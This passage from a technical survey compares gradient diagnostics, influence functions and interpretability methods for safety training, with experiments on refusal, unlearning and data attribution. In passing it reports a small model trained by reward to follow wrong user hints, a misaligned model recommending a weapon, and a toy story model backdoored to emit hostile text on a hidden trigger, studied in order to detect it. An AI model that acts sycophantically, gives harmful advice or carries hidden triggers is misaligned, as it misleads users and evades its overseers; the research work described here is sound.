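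In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user. The model came to follow almost every wrong hint as well when the hints were right at least half of the time, but not when they were right 25% of the time or less. The equation's estimate of the change was within 0.033 of the measured one in every condition. In another experiment, they tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features while a model trained on mathematics, and the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98.

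For a trait with a fixed score, the equation is true by definition, so its accuracy in the experiments mainly shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms. Computing ω also requires the model after the step. Soubki and colleagues accept this and describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

Some measurements taken before training did predict the outcome. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones became less active. But most of this change happened within about five steps, while accuracy kept improving, so the initial correlation indicated the direction of a change better than its size. In the hint experiment, the training data alone would have been enough to predict the result. The questions had four options, so following a hint that is right half the time is better than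 guessing, but following one that is right 25% of the time is not.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast made from the model after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. It estimates that each batch strengthens a behaviour by a constant times π times Ā, where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour and Ā is how much better than average those answers score. The developers fitted the constant to a single run and found that π and Ā together predicted the results more accurately than the behaviour's initial frequency alone. By this formula, a rare behaviour that earns high rewards spreads slowly at first and faster as it becomes common, so a developer who only counted behaviours before training would underestimate how much it spreads.

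## How the diagnostics compare with mechanistic interpretability

Gradients, influence scores and experiments on internal activity can point to different parts of a model, so a developer choosing between them needs a common standard. A fair standard is whether a method predicts the result of an intervention it was not fitted to, such as deleting examples and retraining, freezing weights, or switching off a component on new prompts. The method also has to do better than a random selection of the same number of examples, weights or components, because any large enough intervention changes behaviour.

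Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call it circular to judge one method by whether it picks the same weights as another. This comparison shows only that the two methods agree, and both may be wrong.

Mechanistic interpretability has no automatic advantage over these diagnostics. A patching experiment is an intervention, so it shows what a component does on the prompts tested. Using that result to decide which weights to train or freeze means predicting the effect of a different intervention, and that prediction needs to be tested separately.

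### Attribution patching

Interpretability researchers also rely on gradients. Activation patching takes a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a search through a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. Let M be a score such as the log-probability of a refusal, a the component's current activation, and a + δ the activation to be copied in. Then:

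true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M · δ

This is the same first-order expansion that underlies gradient conflict, with activations in place of weights. The importance score of Wei and colleagues is closely related, since it estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero.

The estimate fails when the score curves between a and a + δ. Suppose the score is M = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is nearly flat at both ends, and the patch changes a from −5 to 5. M rises from 0.007 to 0.993, a true effect of 0.99. But the slope at −5 is only 0.0066, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0066, or about 0.07.

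*AtP* (2024) reports that this kind of failure makes important attention heads look unimportant when they are saturated, meaning that they already give nearly all their attention to one position. It also reports that attribution patching overlooks important components whose large positive and negative effects cancel.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak match between attribution patching's estimates and the results of real patching (R² = 0.27). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper presents as evidence that the estimates were about double what they should be. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and the same spread always give a slope of 0.52, so noise alone could explain the result.

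In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). They therefore add the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the activation. In the example above, this raises the estimate from 0.07 to 0.39, which is still far too low. Splitting the patch into several small steps and correcting each one improves the estimate further.

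The table shows their errors on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With one correction | With five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
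| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the first two tasks and hardly at all on factual recall. In one smaller model, a single correction step raised the error from 22% to 47%, although five steps brought it down to 18%. None of the tasks involved refusals, so the size of the error in safety research is unknown.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. The score is 4.9 in the example above, and they suggest distrusting any estimate that scores over 0.3. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

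Attribution patching can also get the sign wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with direct patching in models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the predicted and measured effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.09). For changes to directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the measured effect was negative. Someone studying refusals could use attribution patching to shortlist components, but should then patch those components directly, along with a random sample of the rest to check for any it missed.

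### Influence on a concept instead of an answer

An ordinary influence function starts from the gradient of an answer's log-probability, so incidental wording in the answer can affect which training examples rank highly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the gradient of v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's activations at one layer on a test input x, and v is a direction that represents a concept, such as evil or sycophancy. The rest of the calculation, including the EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian, is unchanged.

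In one example, a misaligned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned on the full mixture, ranked the examples, removed different shares of them and trained again. A language model then scored the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

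In the reported experiments, Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full mixture and roughly 10 after training on the selected examples. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the ranking, because half of the full mixture was harmless. A random selection of only the harmful examples would have been a stronger baseline.

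The method is no cheaper than ordinary influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161 for influence functions, and neither figure includes estimating the curvature. The savings come from two simpler scores:

- Vector Filter, which is v · a(training example), took 57 seconds.
- Projection Difference, which subtracts the same quantity for the answer the model would have given by itself, took 142 seconds.

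Kowal and colleagues derive both scores from Concept Influence by replacing the Hessian, and then the matrix that links the test and training gradients, with the identity. They call the results first-order approximations, but the derivation doesn't show that these replacements cause only small errors. The evidence for these faster scores therefore comes from retraining, where the results were mixed. The scores did well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions, and with Qwen, Projection Difference was the best method for sycophancy on two datasets. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the mathematics problems.

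A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, a few per cent of them toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the difference in evil scores may come from training on less data, and all three are very low on a scale that runs to 100.

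It is also unclear how much of Concept Influence's advantage comes from interpretability. The ordinary influence functions in this comparison used the gradients of only one to five of the model's most evil answers. Paulo and colleagues' query for bad advice used 440 answers, so it should be much less sensitive to incidental wording. Comparing Concept Influence with that stronger query would show whether the concept direction adds anything. Still, Rosser and Lee found that a classifier on internal activity filtered data much better than EK-FAC, which suggests that the concept direction might help.

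The approach may also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for, whereas an ordinary influence query has to start from a behaviour someone has already noticed. In a toy test, the researchers trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text in response to a hidden trigger. They compared features before and after this training, without using knowledge of the trigger, and computed influence on the new features. The scores ranked the trigger examples well above ordinary ones, with an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

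### Tracing refusal through features

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) investigated how each safety example changes a model's reasons for refusing. They studied layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they chose by intervention. Removing the refusal direction there stopped refusals on all 16 harmful test prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones.

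They trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and kept 75 of its 12,288 features, those whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from the features:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds the feature activations for each prompt, and Y holds the refusal log-probabilities. Each entry of W is the weight of one feature in predicting refusal, and λ keeps these weights from growing too large. Scoring a training example involves taking one gradient step on it and estimating how W changes as a result of the changes in feature activations (ΔX) and refusal log-probabilities (ΔY).

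For example, with one feature, two prompts and λ = 0, the coefficient is 1 if the activations are 1 and 2 and the refusal scores are also 1 and 2. If training raises the second refusal score to 2.5, the coefficient rises to 1.2. If training instead raises the second activation to 2.5, the coefficient falls to 0.83. If it raises both to 2.5, the coefficient stays at 1, even though the model has become more inclined to refuse. The method therefore measures changes in the relationship between features and refusal, and can miss a training example that strengthens both together.

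Training on refusals of harmful requests changed the activations of one feature, which responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, about as much as training on helpful answers to harmless requests did. The refusals raised the refusal probability more, which explains their larger effect on the coefficient. Single examples also affected how the model treated unrelated kinds of request. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as expected, but also between refusal and ordinary requests for trivia.

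The linear model approximates the real one poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing "comply" would score 68.0%. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it scored 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Its coefficients are also hard to interpret. Most of the largest are negative, but many coefficients would have to be negative whatever the features meant, because log-probabilities are never positive, feature activations are never negative, and the linear model has no constant term. Habibi and colleagues attribute the large negative coefficients partly to harmful subjects that the model fails to refuse. They have better evidence for this with the feature on religious and ethnic groups, since the model refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that most activated this feature, compared with 43% overall.

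Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model after removing examples whose main effects seemed to fall on the wrong features. They used 200 training examples, half of them refusals. A language model judged the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and its accuracy and precision figures imply these counts:

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
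| None (original model) | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| After automatic removal | 96 | 36 |
| After removal with human review | 96 | 28 |

Automatic removal made almost no difference. Human review reduced needless refusals by ten, about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The experiment used one random seed and had no random-removal control. The removals also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers, which could by itself change how often the model refuses. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary. The method can help a person choose which examples to check, but it has not yet passed the test that influence scores passed in the bad-advice experiments.

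### Whether locating a behaviour shows where to change it

Even an accurate account of where a behaviour happens may not show where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, they gave the model "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the subject, which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

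Next, they edited the model at different layers to make it give a false answer. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, editing there should work best, but they found no such relationship. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

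Those figures slightly overstate the case, because the editing method, ROME, succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

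"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concludes that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where a model carries information while producing an answer, but an edit elsewhere can override that information. Similarly, a layer that causes a refusal in a patching experiment may not be the best layer to train or freeze.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behaviour was located correctly. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an experiment that made Alpaca-7B more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because classifiers could detect truthfulness in their activity. With the original adjustment, these heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then used preference training to find the best adjustment for any given set of heads. With these optimized adjustments, 16 random heads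 often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 heads tried one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the classifier test.

This shows that the value of a random control depends on the intervention applied to it. A crude adjustment can make the chosen heads look special when a better one would work on almost any head. The result doesn't rule out that the chosen heads contribute to truthful answers, since training can give a head a role it did not have before.

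*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied safety neurons) tested whether locating the components important to a task helps in choosing which ones to train. The researchers trained only the 800 most important components in Mistral-7B and compared the results with training 800 random ones. Both methods beat training the whole model, but on arithmetic and four other tasks the located components had no clear advantage over the random ones. The set of important components had changed during training, especially in the attention layers. Arithmetic improved when the researchers instead trained the components that would be important after ordinary fine-tuning, but finding those required fine-tuning the model first.

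They found a small exception in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget something. When they trained only located components to forget hazardous biology, the model answered 73.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 71.6% for random components. On a simple pattern-copying skill, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. They attribute the difference to factual knowledge being mostly in MLP layers, where the important components move less.

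In one comparison, researchers identified components in three ways. The set that changed least during later training was found by a version of attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate patching. They suggest that this is because training itself follows gradients. If so, gradients could predict the effects of further training better than real patching does, even if they are less accurate about what the model does now.

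*LACUNA* makes the best case for locating knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues taught models of 1 and 7 billion parameters personal details about invented people. They restricted training on each group of people to a random 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the information was. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but mostly missed these weights, and the details could resurface under attack. Given the correct location, even a simple gradient method erased the details and resisted such attacks.

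Ordinary models are unlikely to be as tidy, because their training doesn't confine a fact to a chosen set of weights. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) also found, in a controlled experiment, that correctly locating inserted information did not predict which intervention would work better. The best weights to change depended on the unlearning objective and the kind of information. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. Changing only the components that produce the answer could leave the fact accessible in other ways.

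### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by the best test each has passed so far. "Weight overlap" means the importance scores that Wei and colleagues introduced, and "curvature-weighted overlap" means the Overlap Score of Springer and colleagues.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Relative cost | Best test passed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Will a small step on one objective harm the other? | Weights; data for both objectives | Low | Combined with ablation, it picked heads that lost less ability than random ones (Cai) | Weakly related to harm in multi-task learning |
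| Influence functions | Which examples produced a behaviour? | Weights; training data; a query | High: a gradient for every example, plus curvature | Removing top-ranked bad advice reduced misalignment over twelve retrainings (Paulo) | Deleting examples from a large mixture had weak, inconsistent effects |
| Weight overlap | Do two behaviours depend on the same weights? | Weights; prompts for both behaviours | Low | Weights found with one type of harm also controlled others (Orgad) | The set changes with the dataset, and freezing it may not preserve safety |
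| Curvature-weighted overlap | Did an update move the model in directions that matter to safety? | Weights before and after training; safety prompts | Moderate | It separated openly harmful data from ordinary data in full fine-tuning (Springer) | No clear relation to harm with LoRA |
| Ablation and patching | Does this component affect the behaviour now? | Weights and internal activity; sometimes two trained models | High for a full search, low for a shortlist | Patching safety neurons closed most of the safety gap; random neurons had no effect | A poor guide to where to edit (Hase) |
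| Sparse autoencoders | Which concepts are involved? | Internal activity; a trained autoencoder | High to train, low to use | A toxic-persona feature controlled emergent misalignment (OpenAI) | A model built on the features may predict behaviour poorly (Habibi) |

A developer planning safety training can use the dot product of the safety and utility gradients as a low-compute first check, as long as the utility data covers the abilities at risk. The result should lead to a short trial run rather than a decision, since a small or positive value does not show that the training is safe.

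If a model has already picked up a bad behaviour and the responsible training examples are easy to recognise, the developer can filter the data with a language model or a classifier such as WildGuard. Influence functions or Concept Influence are more useful when the examples are hard to recognise. In either case, the developer should retrain without the suspected examples before concluding that they caused the behaviour.

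Patching is the best way to explain how a finished model produces a refusal. It is also more reliable than a gradient map when the two disagree about what a component does now. If they disagree about which layers to freeze, neither is reliable enough to settle the question, and the developer has to train the model with each set of layers frozen and compare the results.

Nobody seems to have run all of these methods on one model and tested them against the same intervention. Researchers could use each method to rank the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, then apply safety training to each layer alone and measure the general ability lost per point of safety gained. That would give 32 data points for every method, compared with the four behind Cai and colleagues' correlations, and would show whether methods that need more compute predict the alignment tax better.

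Such a test would still cover only a small model. None of the direct comparisons between gradient methods and interpretability used a model close to the size of a frontier model. Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching in language models of up to 9 billion parameters, the Concept Influence experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion, and the refusal-tracing experiment used a model with 3 billion. Some of the influence and weight-overlap studies used larger models, of up to 70 billion parameters.

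Frontier laboratories have published more about using interpretability on their own models than about using these diagnostics. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is one example. Zhang and Wang cite two studies co-written by Lindsey of Anthropic, on circuit tracing (2025) and emotion concepts (2026), as examples of attribution applied to sparse autoencoder features, so at least one laboratory uses gradients in its interpretability work. No laboratory seems to have published a check for gradient conflict or weight overlap between safety and capability on a released frontier model, though some may run such checks privately.
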